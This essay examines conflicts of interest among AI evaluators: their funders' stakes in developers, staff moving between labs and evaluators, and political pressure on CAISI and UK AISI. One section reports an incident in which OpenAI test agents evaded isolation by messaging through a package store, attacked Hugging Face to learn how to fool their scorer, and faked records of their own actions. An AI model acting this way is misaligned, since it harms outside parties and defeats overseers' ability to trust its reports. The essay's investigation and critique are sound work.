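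Goodfire is an interpretability start-up, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from the calculations inside it. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* named Anthropic among the investors in an April 2025 funding round led by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. Menlo Ventures' *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* called this Anthropic's first direct investment in another company. Goodfire had already received money from the Anthology Fund, which Menlo runs with Anthropic.

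In the summer of 2026, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company, Sam Altman and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire, Apollo, METR and Transluce as the four outside organisations that would "independently evaluate" its models and safeguards.

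Goodfire was therefore assessing OpenAI, which had wanted to buy it, while Anthropic, OpenAI's direct competitor, was one of Goodfire's investors. These ties could bias the assessment in opposite directions. Anthropic may gain customers if OpenAI looks unsafe, but Goodfire's shareholders, including Anthropic if it still holds its shares, could make a great deal of money if OpenAI returned with a better offer. Nobody outside can measure either tie's influence, so outsiders cannot know whether the two cancel out.

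*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) notes that the public announcements confirm the investment and the assessment agreement but don't say whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. A small stake with no special rights gives an investor little influence over daily work, while a board seat or a right to see confidential information would be much more serious.

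The purpose of Goodfire's work is a better reason for caution than Anthropic's stake. Goodfire will use its platform to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to help monitor and debug training. The work is primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI", and is glad that OpenAI is getting the help. That description seems right. The work could make OpenAI's models safer, but being announced alongside three assessments by others doesn't make it an outside check on OpenAI's claims.

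### Donors who own part of a developer

Transluce and METR are non-profits, so no developer can buy shares in them. Their donors can own shares in developers, though.

Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* is unusually specific about the organization's funding. In 2025, 32% of Transluce's revenue came from employees of Anthropic and 6% from employees of OpenAI, all as unrestricted donations from their personal holdings. Transluce received nothing from the companies themselves. As of November 2026, it had carried out no paid evaluations, although its policy allows them if it discloses the payment.

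People who work at AI companies often own shares in them, so a damaging report could cost some of these donors money. This could affect Transluce even if no donor complained, because its managers know where more than a third of the 2025 budget came from and may hope for more next year. But people who fund an evaluator presumably want it to evaluate, and some may give because they worry about what their employer is building.

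Transluce doesn't publish how many donors it has, though that number would help readers judge the risk. Losing one donor would hardly matter if forty Anthropic employees gave the 32%, but it would be a crisis if one employee gave all of it. Transluce also counts donors as developer employees only if they worked for a developer when they gave, so its percentages leave out outside investors and former Anthropic employees, even those who kept every share.

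These donations also complicate Transluce's new work at OpenAI, since the larger share came from a competitor's staff. Transluce's policy for handling this is sensible on paper. When Transluce publishes findings about a particular system, it must disclose funding from the developer, the developer's immediate competitors and the employees of either. The policy also bars Transluce's personnel, including board members and contractors, from evaluating a developer's systems if they have a significant financial interest in that developer, but this rule does not apply to donors.

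METR has stricter rules about who may donate but gives less detail about the amounts. It can't accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. It began to receive money on an institutional scale through The Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. Its other supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It also has a small technical contract with the European AI Office. AISI is on the list too, so METR has ties to both AISI and Transluce.

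METR's published rule covers employees, however, and does not exclude investors. For example, METR received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter essay from June 2026, reports that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, backs this fund and that he led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in May 2021. The tie between METR and this Anthropic investor is fairly remote, and METR has many other supporters. METR lists their names without amounts, so a reader can't tell how large this contribution was.

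Donors with no particular stake in a developer are the least worrying, but they can still influence an evaluator. A foundation that supports an evaluator because it fears an AI catastrophe may be more excited by an alarming result than a dull one, and an evaluator hoping for renewed funding may notice. Any large donor can also stop giving. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found that Redwood Research's annual revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. Redwood kept working by spending its reserves. The tax filing doesn't explain the fall, which may reflect when grants arrived. Still, an organisation that can lose nearly all its income in a year has good reason to keep its main donors happy.

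### How few funders there are

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, gives the broadest picture so far of how typical the individual cases are. It traces every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation behind it, and then to that organisation's funders, mapping 519 evaluations.

Developers had carried out 68% of these evaluations themselves, and others had carried out the remaining 166 or so. There were few outside evaluators, and the same ones worked with several developers. In some cases, a developer had funded an evaluator that helped evaluate it.

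The 68% figure is based on the number of evaluations developers cite, not how much each contributes. A quick benchmark and a month of expert testing both count once, so outside work might contribute more or less than its share suggests. System cards also exclude some of the most independent work, such as CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2.

The study also found that a small set of charities, companies and governments supplied much of the funding behind evaluators. Some funders would turn up repeatedly even if the money were handed out at random, so the researchers compared the real pattern with what chance would produce. The real funding was significantly more concentrated.

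A statistically significant result makes coincidence a poor explanation for the same funders recurring, but it doesn't show that they own stakes in developers. Donors choose whom to support, and a few often dominate a small field, so the same names can recur without such stakes.

The researchers acknowledge that they could map only what evaluators and funders disclose. If some developer money is hidden, financial ties are more common than the study shows. Hidden money could also make the field's funding more or less concentrated than it looks, depending on whether it comes from one large donor or hundreds of small ones. Even Epoch AI, which is fairly open, lists only donations of $70,000 or more and may omit contracts worth less than $30,000.

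Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, supplied around 96% of the donated money Epoch AI lists, leaving aside paid contracts and a Schmidt Sciences grant with no published amount. Its nine listed grants since June 2022 add up to about $47.8 million, including $22.7 million in October 2026 alone. All the other listed donations with a stated amount come to about $2.2 million. Losing this funder would presumably hurt Epoch AI far more than losing any one client.

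Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, invited proposals for work on capability evaluations, arguing that evaluations were not on track to play the role people expected and that outside evaluators already faced significant limits on access. Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks*, relying on an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, puts the funder's technical AI safety grants at $28 million in 2024, with 68% for evaluations and benchmarks. That would be about $19 million, though the figure is second-hand and covers only recorded grants.

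The wider estimates are less reliable. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* attributes 30 to 40% of all tracked AI safety funding to Coefficient Giving, based on roughly $336 million since 2017. Later the essay gives the same $336 million as Coefficient Giving's total for all causes since 2011. Both descriptions can't be right, and the second is hard to reconcile with $47.8 million for Epoch AI alone. The claim that Coefficient Giving dominates AI safety funding is more credible than the percentage, partly because Coefficient Giving itself published a post titled "AI safety and security need more funders".

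Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Good Ventures, the philanthropic organization of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, whose philanthropy includes Schmidt Sciences, both invested in the 2021 Anthropic funding round that Tallinn led. So three of the funders that appear repeatedly on evaluators' funder lists have a founder or backer who invested early in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company's technical staff in January 2025. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that his job there had directly influenced Coefficient Giving's grants.

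### Does a charity in between break the influence?

Bak-Coleman doubts that placing a tax-exempt organisation between AI investors and an evaluator cuts off any meaningful influence. In his account, billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up organisations that claim to be independent evaluators, and people move freely among all three. He asks readers to imagine the same structure in the oil industry, with BP and Shell as the companies, "Carboniferous Giving" as the charity and "Cleaner Futures" as the evaluator. He suggests that few people would call that evaluator independent.

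Bak-Coleman also uses METR's own test for conflicts of interest. METR asks staff who work on an assessment to write down every detail of a potential conflict and consider whether a reasonable outsider who read it would have "materially less trust in the assessment". He applies the test to donors and to the field as a whole, and thinks many outsiders would answer yes.

The oil comparison is effective but not quite fair. Oil companies would be paying for research on their own products, whereas Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook. The Open Philanthropy grants that *Who Funds the Watchdogs* traces began in 2017, four years before the Anthropic round, so his investment can't have been the original motive for them, though it could still affect what he or his advisers want from them now. The donors' known stakes are mostly in Anthropic, so the comparison fits an evaluation of Claude better than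 one of GPT-5.5, where a donor with Anthropic shares might welcome a bad result.

Bak-Coleman anticipates the reply that some of the billionaires have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles. This matters because the donor no longer gets richer when the share price rises. But if the charity still holds the shares, its future grants depend on their value. An evaluator that relies on those grants would then have an indirect interest in the success of a company it tests, even if nobody involved sought personal gain. Selling the shares would remove this interest.

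Evaluators can also reply that donors have no say over what they publish. Transluce refuses any funding that would give a funder editorial control or forbid an area of inquiry. Such rules protect a particular report quite well, since a donor who wanted a paragraph removed would have to break an explicit agreement. But donors still choose which organisations to start and which to keep funding, and can reasonably choose people who share their view of the risks. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* cites a hiring post from May 2026 in which Coefficient Giving described identifying gaps in the field, recruiting founders and creating new grantees to fill them. This may be excellent philanthropy, but it also means that an evaluator with a very different outlook might never exist, and comparing drafts of other evaluators' reports wouldn't show that it was missing.

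SaferAI, a non-profit that scores twelve AI companies on their safety practices, is a rare case where an evaluator's financial ties can be compared with its output. The essay identifies Tallinn as its main funder, and an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board and comments on its rating method. Anthropic consistently ranks first, as a critic would expect. But SaferAI has also lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9, and then to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5, which an evaluator controlled by its donor would be unlikely to do. The ranking is harder to interpret, because it could reflect either favouritism or better safety practices at Anthropic. A second scorer with no money from Anthropic's investors could help settle this by applying the same 65 criteria.

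Bak-Coleman would say that this misses his point, which is about structure and public trust, not anyone's intentions. He is right that the appearance of independence matters by itself, and the funding structure damages it. As for actual independence, his essay establishes ties and a plausible route for influence, but it doesn't identify a finding that changed as a result.

The most practical defence is that nobody else will pay. Evaluation is expensive, partly because METR, as Barnes explains, must hire people who could otherwise work at the developers. Even organisations that look for several donors tend to find the same ones. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as principal supporters of FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies how AI systems fail under attack. An evaluator that refused money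 from all three to protect its reputation might lose most of its staff.

METR is the best evidence that evaluators have some choice of funders. Its predecessor received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) in 2022, and METR does not name Coefficient Giving among its current funders. But METR is one of the best-known evaluators, and a new organisation may not be able to attract METR's funders, such as Pew and The Audacious Project.

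Money with no link to developers may also become a smaller share of evaluators' funding. In January 2026, Anthropic's seven co-founders pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that this could come to $37.8 billion, based on reported ownership stakes and the company's valuation at the time. The founders named no recipients. If 1% of that sum went to evaluators, they would receive nearly eight times what Coefficient Giving has given Epoch AI in total, all from people whose company they test.

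## Checking staff ties between evaluators and developers

People at an evaluator can also have a financial stake in a developer if they hold shares from an old job or an early investment. Ian Hogarth, the tech investor who chairs AISI, was an early backer of Anthropic. The Star reported that he sold his stake after joining AISI. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and had a prospective value of $900 billion by mid-2026, so the sale probably cost him a great deal. He called the choice "expensive" but right.

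An evaluator's employee who has a financial stake in a developer can end that tie by selling the stake. Other ties are harder to end. The employee may have friends at the developer, want to work there, be married to someone on its board, or have learned there which risks to take seriously.

| Tie | How it could change a finding | What a rule can do |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in the developer | A damaging report costs the evaluator's employee money | Remove the tie by requiring a sale |
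| Past employment | Loyalty, a grudge, or reluctance to criticise one's own old work | Keep the person off the former employer's cases for a set time |
| Hope of a future job | Gentle treatment, or a display of skill | Delay the move with a cooling-off period, though the hope remains |
| Family and close friendship | A harsh finding hurts someone the employee cares about | Keep the person off the case, though colleagues may still feel awkward |
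| Shared outlook | Evaluator and developer overlook the same things | Very little |

Evaluators' published rules are strictest about owning shares in developers. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from taking part in its evaluation. METR promises more broadly to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and to disclose in its reports any that remain. Disclosure can cover a marriage or a friendship, but readers must then decide how much the tie matters.

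### Where evaluators' staff come from

Jade Leung, chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute (AISI), used to lead the governance team at OpenAI. Leung also advises the prime minister on AI, which is a tie to the government rather than to a developer. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. AISI describes Irving and its research director, Chris Summerfield, as having "collectively led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford". This wording makes it hard to tell who worked where, which readers need to know to judge a particular evaluation.

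AISI doesn't say in its account of its leaders whether any of them kept shares in a former employer. It could disclose this in one sentence, and the information would be more useful than their old job titles.

METR has recruited from developers more recently. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 and announced on 11 September that he would soon join METR. According to International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026), Josh Engels was leaving Google DeepMind for independent safety research around the same time. METR now lists Engels among its technical staff.

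In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), Benton argues that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. He thinks Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's that summer partly through luck. He doesn't write like someone hoping to return to Anthropic, and if his past biases him, it could as easily make him too harsh on the company as too gentle. METR has since published reviews of Anthropic's risk report, so it matters whether he worked on them and whether he still has Anthropic shares.

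### The Hugging Face investigation

The staff tie that has attracted the most attention concerns the incident Benton had in mind. In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into software through a specified flaw and retrieve a "flag" as proof. An estimated 30 to 40% of the targets were impossible to break into that way. The agents were meant to be isolated from one another, but some discovered they could exchange messages through an internal store of software packages.

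About 1,200 agents used the resulting message board, and around 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. They believed the scorer would check their transcripts for signs of cheating, but OpenAI had not turned on any such check.

OpenAI let three outsiders investigate. Two were METR employees, and the third, from Redwood Research, was under contract to METR. They published their findings on 26 August as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and took no fee, but used roughly $400,000 of free model credits. OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The investigators could describe the terms of their work, and they stated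 that, apart from what the report noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, the non-profit that METR was once part of. On 9 September, two weeks after the report came out, Axios reported his appointment to the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation, which controls the company, in *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). He also joined the foundation's safety and security committee.

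METR's spokesperson answered that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. It is still unclear when he and OpenAI began to discuss the seat. Boards rarely recruit someone in two weeks. If the talks began in July or August, the investigator's spouse had a prospective position at OpenAI while the investigator was still working on the report. METR or OpenAI could resolve this by publishing the date of the first conversation.

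The next step is to check whether the staff ties changed any findings, and the evidence mostly suggests they did not. The report is very unflattering to OpenAI. The investigators found that agents knew the attack was outside their task and very rarely considered telling a human, and that about 7% of the transcripts they checked contained faked records of the agents' own actions.

The investigators first had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they questioned how OpenAI had assembled the data and noted gaps, OpenAI gave them a broader set of 1,196. This led the investigators to substantially revise the report.

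OpenAI published its own account of the incident, so the two reports can be roughly compared. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator who had found OpenAI's account disappointing and short on self-reflection was startled by how much more alarming the outside investigators' report was. One investigator then published a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, that called the attack "a major warning shot", which would be an odd thing to write for someone protecting OpenAI.

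Softer treatment of OpenAI could still have affected which questions were examined, even if it didn't affect the answers. METR and OpenAI agreed to leave out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how well it had investigated the incident, and how training had produced the behaviour. Findings on these subjects could have hurt OpenAI's management most. But the two organisations negotiated the scope, and no public evidence connects it to the marriage.

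The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They disclosed that this affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their substantive conclusions. All three investigators were under this pressure, so replacing the one married to Christiano would not have removed it.

The marriage matters more for future work than it did for this report. Christiano's committee now oversees safety practices across OpenAI, and METR has since begun a new assessment there. If his spouse took part, the investigator would be judging work that Christiano helps to supervise. METR should keep the investigator off such cases, even though it would lose an experienced person on them, because disclosing the marriage would probably not satisfy an informed outsider.

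### Moves from evaluators to developers

Christiano is also the clearest documented case of someone moving from a government institute towards a developer, although he has not left the institute. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he is a senior technical adviser at CAISI, where he has worked on evaluating frontier models. He will now take no part in OpenAI-related matters there or in any model evaluations.

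The second part of that recusal is important because a rule that covered only OpenAI's models would have let a member of the OpenAI foundation's board help evaluate Anthropic's and Google's models. But even with the recusal, his CAISI colleagues will still know when they test an OpenAI model that someone they work with sits on the board of the foundation that controls the company.

Another, less direct departure was that of Herbie Bradley, who helped set up AISI and is now founding an AI start-up in San Francisco, according to an article from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA).

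A few individual cases can't show how common these moves are. Measuring that would require tracking everyone who has worked at an evaluator, including those who stayed or went to a university. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi did something similar for American bank regulators in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), using a large sample of publicly available CVs. The same method could work for AI evaluators, since many of their staff have public profiles. The data would need to include the dates of moves and which developers each person had evaluated, because a tester who joins a company they never assessed is a much smaller concern.

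### Why evaluators hire insiders anyway

The case for hiring from developers is strong. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier labs are well suited to evaluating models. Someone who has trained a large model knows which internal records exist, which settings can inflate a test result, and when a developer's explanation doesn't make sense. The Hugging Face investigators needed this kind of knowledge to ask how OpenAI had selected their transcripts, and an outsider with no ties or experience might have accepted the first 285 without asking.

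Governments can't easily hire people with this expertise. Below its senior leaders, AISI pays up to £145,000 a year, which is high for the British civil service, but many of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there. An institute that also refused to hire anyone who had worked for a developer, or banned its staff from joining one for several years after they left, would have even fewer candidates. It might be independent but lack the expertise to find problems in the models it tests.

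People who give up that much money have also shown that they care about something else, which is better evidence of their motives than a signed declaration. However, some of them call the job a "tour of duty", which suggests that they may not stay. Their choice is admirable because the pay gap is large, but that gap will still exist when they consider leaving.

Insiders can also help an evaluator get access. CEPA's article, whose author holds a Google-named policy fellowship, credits AISI's recruitment from Google DeepMind and other labs with helping to build trust with companies. Developers may well share more with testers they know and respect. But this trust resembles what Kwak described among bank regulators, who more readily accepted views from people they saw as part of their own group. Friendships with a developer's staff can help an evaluator get better data, but they can also make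 the evaluator slower to doubt what the developer says.

AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. So far, these results don't suggest that AISI staff who used to work for developers are lenient toward them. Leniency could still have affected what AISI tested or published, and the results can't rule that out.

### Evidence from other revolving doors

Economists use the term "revolving door" for the movement of staff between regulators and the firms they oversee, and have studied it in fields with much better records than AI. One of the two main theories is that officials go easy on firms that might hire them. The other is that officials act tough to show future employers how good they are.

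The behavior of patent examiners fits the first theory. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Tabakovic and Wollmann compared how examiners at the US patent office treated different firms, mainly law firms that file applications for clients. Examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them, and much of this leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them. Later patents also cited the resulting patents less often, which suggests the examiners had approved weaker inventions.

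Credit analysts are an even closer parallel, because they publish judgements on companies rather than granting them legal rights. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) examines analysts who left a rating agency for a company they had rated, and compares their ratings of that company with those from other agencies. Before moving, the analysts inflated their future employers' ratings but showed no sign of doing so for the other companies they covered. This is good evidence that the prospect of a job caused the inflation, because a generally lenient analyst would have inflated the other ratings too.

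The pattern looks different in securities enforcement. In *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (2015), deHaan, Kedia, Koh and colleagues studied 336 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission and 284 of their civil cases about misleading accounts, from 1990 to 2007. They measured toughness by the damages collected, whether criminal proceedings followed and whether the case named the chief executive. Overall, the results fitted the theory that lawyers show off their skill by being strict. The researchers also found some evidence that lawyers based in Washington were more lenient, so the agency may have had both strict and lenient lawyers.

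The study of bank regulators also gives little support to the idea that officials simply trade leniency for jobs. More people left regulation for the private sector when enforcement was intense, although even more entered regulation at those times. Lucca and colleagues suggest that banks were paying for knowledge of the rules. An official who hopes to be hired for that knowledge might prefer complicated rules, which would make it more valuable.

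The type of employer explains only part of the difference between these cases. SEC lawyers often go to law firms that defend companies, and a law firm can admire a lawyer who was hard on somebody else. But the patent examiners also went mainly to law firms, and they were still lenient towards their future employers. The credit analysts joined companies they had rated. An AI evaluator who moves to a developer is usually in the analysts' position, because there are few developers and the main evaluators have tested most of them.

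On the other hand, developers want to hire people who are good at breaking models. A tester who finds a universal jailbreak in six hours is likely to impress employers, including the company that made the model. I expect this incentive to be much weaker in work that involves judging management, such as reviewing whether a developer's safety case is adequate. A critical review also shows skill, but the executives it criticises may read it.

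This incentive is probably weaker still when the evaluator works in private, since only the developer then sees how hard the tester tried.

All four studies concern people who left for industry, so they are poor evidence about Leung, Irving or Benton, who moved in the opposite direction. The credit-rating design would work well for evaluators who later join a developer. A researcher could compare their past findings with another evaluator's on the same model.

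### The charge of closeness to effective altruism

Effective altruism is a movement that urges people to use evidence and reason to do the most good they can. It grew out of a 2009 pledge by two Oxford philosophers to give at least 10% of their income to effective charities. Part of the movement now focuses on preventing an AI catastrophe.

In September 2026, Trump administration officials began to attack effective altruism by name. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported that the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" and that Emil Michael, a department under secretary, called the ideology behind the push for AI safety "pretty dystopian". Curi found that critics had singled out some evaluators, including individuals at METR, for close ties to the movement. Some White House officials and AI executives also considered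 existing evaluators too close to the top AI companies.

These separate accusations imply different mistakes. A developer that captured an evaluator would want mild findings about its own models, and perhaps harsh ones about a rival's. A movement that fears human extinction would have more reason to welcome alarming findings about every developer. It could also steer evaluators towards loss of control and biological weapons, and away from more ordinary harms.

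One can check for that kind of bias by comparing an evaluator's results with those of a competent evaluator outside the movement, or by seeing whether its warnings come true. Comparing its treatment of two developers would not expose the bias, because both would look too dangerous. Contractors such as Booz Allen already evaluate AI systems for clients and could provide the outside comparison, although they have an incentive to please those clients.

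METR does have ties to the effective altruism movement. Its supporters include the pooled funds of Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, both close to the movement, and the Effective Altruism Forum republished the investigator's essay on the Hugging Face attack. But METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't fit the theory that METR exaggerates, though it is only one report. METR could have led with an alarming number, the far longer time horizon it got by counting the model's cheating as success. Instead, it kept to its standard method and reached a fairly calm conclusion about the model's abilities.

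Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reported that many effective altruists also work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Scribner cites a Time investigation that found deep ties to the movement among Anthropic's early staff and funders, though neither Dario nor Daniela Amodei has identified as an effective altruist. An evaluator from the same circles might therefore exaggerate the danger of AI in general but trust Anthropic too much. To show bias, critics need to specify which of these they mean and point to a finding that fits.

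David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former White House AI czar, combines the two accusations. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* quotes him describing a "doomer industrial complex" carrying out a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". This is close to Stigler's original idea that established firms seek regulation because it keeps out competitors. If Sacks is right, an alarming evaluation could help the largest developers even when it embarrasses them. But he would need to show that developers had influenced the evaluators' findings to bring about such regulation, not just that some developers might benefit from it.

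The officials making these charges have an interest too, since the administration opposes most AI regulation and alarming findings make regulation more likely. They may still be right about the ties. But a shared outlook is the hardest tie to address with rules. An evaluator can require its staff to sell shares or stay off a case, but it can't sensibly require them to stop believing that AI is dangerous. It can recruit people who disagree and publish enough data for sceptics to check its work. If a government instead excluded testers for their philosophy, it would gain influence over which findings are likely to appear.

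## Judging a government institute: CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute

Governments already have this kind of influence over the institutes they run. A publicly funded institute doesn't need fees from developers, or donations from people who own shares in them, so it avoids most of the financial ties that complicate private evaluators' work. But ministers set its budget and choose its leaders, and they often want something from developers, such as data centres, jobs or a lead over China. A tester could soften a finding because the minister would prefer good news, without ever speaking to the developer.

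Four questions help to judge how exposed an institute is:

- Who appoints its head, and who can dismiss that person?
- Who can stop it from publishing?
- Does a statute set out its mission, or can a minister rewrite it?
- What happens after it finds something bad?

Events between June 2025 and November 2026 provide answers to most of these questions for CAISI. Less has happened to AISI, so there is less evidence of what British ministers would do under pressure.

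### CAISI's new mission

The Commerce Department created CAISI's predecessor in November 2023 at President Biden's direction. Congress never wrote its duties into law, so the next administration's Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, was able to change them with an announcement in June 2025. NIST (2025) described CAISI as "industry's primary point of contact" in government for testing and joint research. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes Lutnick's complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

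CAISI serves as a point of contact for companies, a job it does well when they like dealing with it, but it also tests their products and sometimes has to tell them that one is dangerous. The same people can do both jobs, and CAISI needs good relations with developers because they give it access voluntarily. But its mission as a point of contact gives staff a reason to value those relations for their own sake.

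In its AI Action Plan, the administration also directed CAISI to study Chinese frontier models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results "as appropriate". CAISI then evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and found that they lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. In NIST's announcement, Lutnick credited the Action Plan and said the report clearly showed that "American AI dominates".

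Nothing suggests that CAISI's staff got DeepSeek's scores wrong. Politics influenced which model was evaluated and how the result was used. Lutnick had an obvious reason to want a critical report on a Chinese model and no similar reason to want one on an American model, so CAISI's published work may give a lopsided picture even if every number is right.

### A director who lasted four days

In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to run CAISI. He started on a Monday and had left by that Thursday. The Washington Post, as summarised in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), reported that the White House had forced him out. Officials were concerned about his work at Anthropic, and some senior White House figures had not known in advance that he had been selected. The department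 told Mitchell that it had picked someone else while Burns was still being onboarded. Both accounts may be true, since the White House could have told the department to change its choice.

Anthropic was in open conflict with the administration at the time. It had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth had declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security".

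It was reasonable to hesitate over Burns because he would have overseen tests of his recent employer and its competitors, and an informed outsider might have trusted the results less. But he had already addressed the financial conflict of interest. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote that Burns had given up valuable Anthropic stock to take the job. The department could also have kept him off Anthropic's cases for a year or two.

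A few months later, CAISI handled its adviser Paul Christiano's arguably closer tie to OpenAI through a recusal. The cases aren't equivalent, because an adviser has much less power than a director, but the contrast suggests that Burns's main problem was which company he had worked for, rather than that he had worked for a developer at all.

The dismissal could affect later findings even if no one intervenes again. A director who remembers what happened to Burns may hesitate to sign a report that reflects well on Anthropic, or badly on a company the White House likes.

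The department replaced Burns with Chris Fall, who had led the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that, according to a Commerce official, his appointment was always meant to be temporary. The part of the department's April statement that Mitchell quoted presented him as the next director and didn't mention a temporary role. Quartz (2026) noted that nobody had given a reason for his departure, so his resignation isn't good evidence of political pressure.

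Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST on 30 June, took over as CAISI's acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but CAISI still had none in November. This leaves CAISI in a weak position, because Raman also runs all of NIST and can't give much time to defending one small unit against a cabinet secretary.

### The order to stop publishing

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. Under its voluntary framework, developers could give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before wider release. According to a letter from Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, published with *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), the order also directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring models'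 cyber abilities, and let the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers.

The next week, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had directed CAISI to stop publishing reports on its model reviews. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarised the Journal's story, described this as a pause while the government implemented the order, amid growing concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. This explanation came from unnamed sources. On the record, a White House spokeswoman said only that the president's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort" involving many agencies.

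Security concerns can justify withholding some findings, but they don't explain very well which reports CAISI still publishes. CAISI (2026) released an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 17 July, five weeks after the Journal's story. Six days later, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Both reports found that the model's safeguards allow it to help develop cyber exploits. An attacker could download GLM-5.2 and would soon be able to download Kimi K3, so these findings are probably more useful to criminals than a similar warning about an American model that its developer keeps behind filters.

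Confidentiality may explain the difference better, because reports on American models can draw on private information from their developers. The public now gets CAISI's warnings about foreign models but not about American ones.

The halt is narrower than some accounts imply. NIST's list of CAISI's output has no separate assessment of an American model since June, but it does include guidance on preparing for incidents, a draft on measuring how much AI helps people carry out a task, and an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model from August. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from 8 November, described CAISI more broadly as having stopped publishing its research.

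Such assessments seem to have been rare even before the halt. The most recent on NIST's list are joint pre-release tests with the British institute, the last from December 2024. The June order may therefore have stopped reports that CAISI was preparing, or might have prepared, more than it interrupted a regular series. CAISI still includes American models in its reports on Chinese ones for comparison, and it found GLM-5.2's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2.

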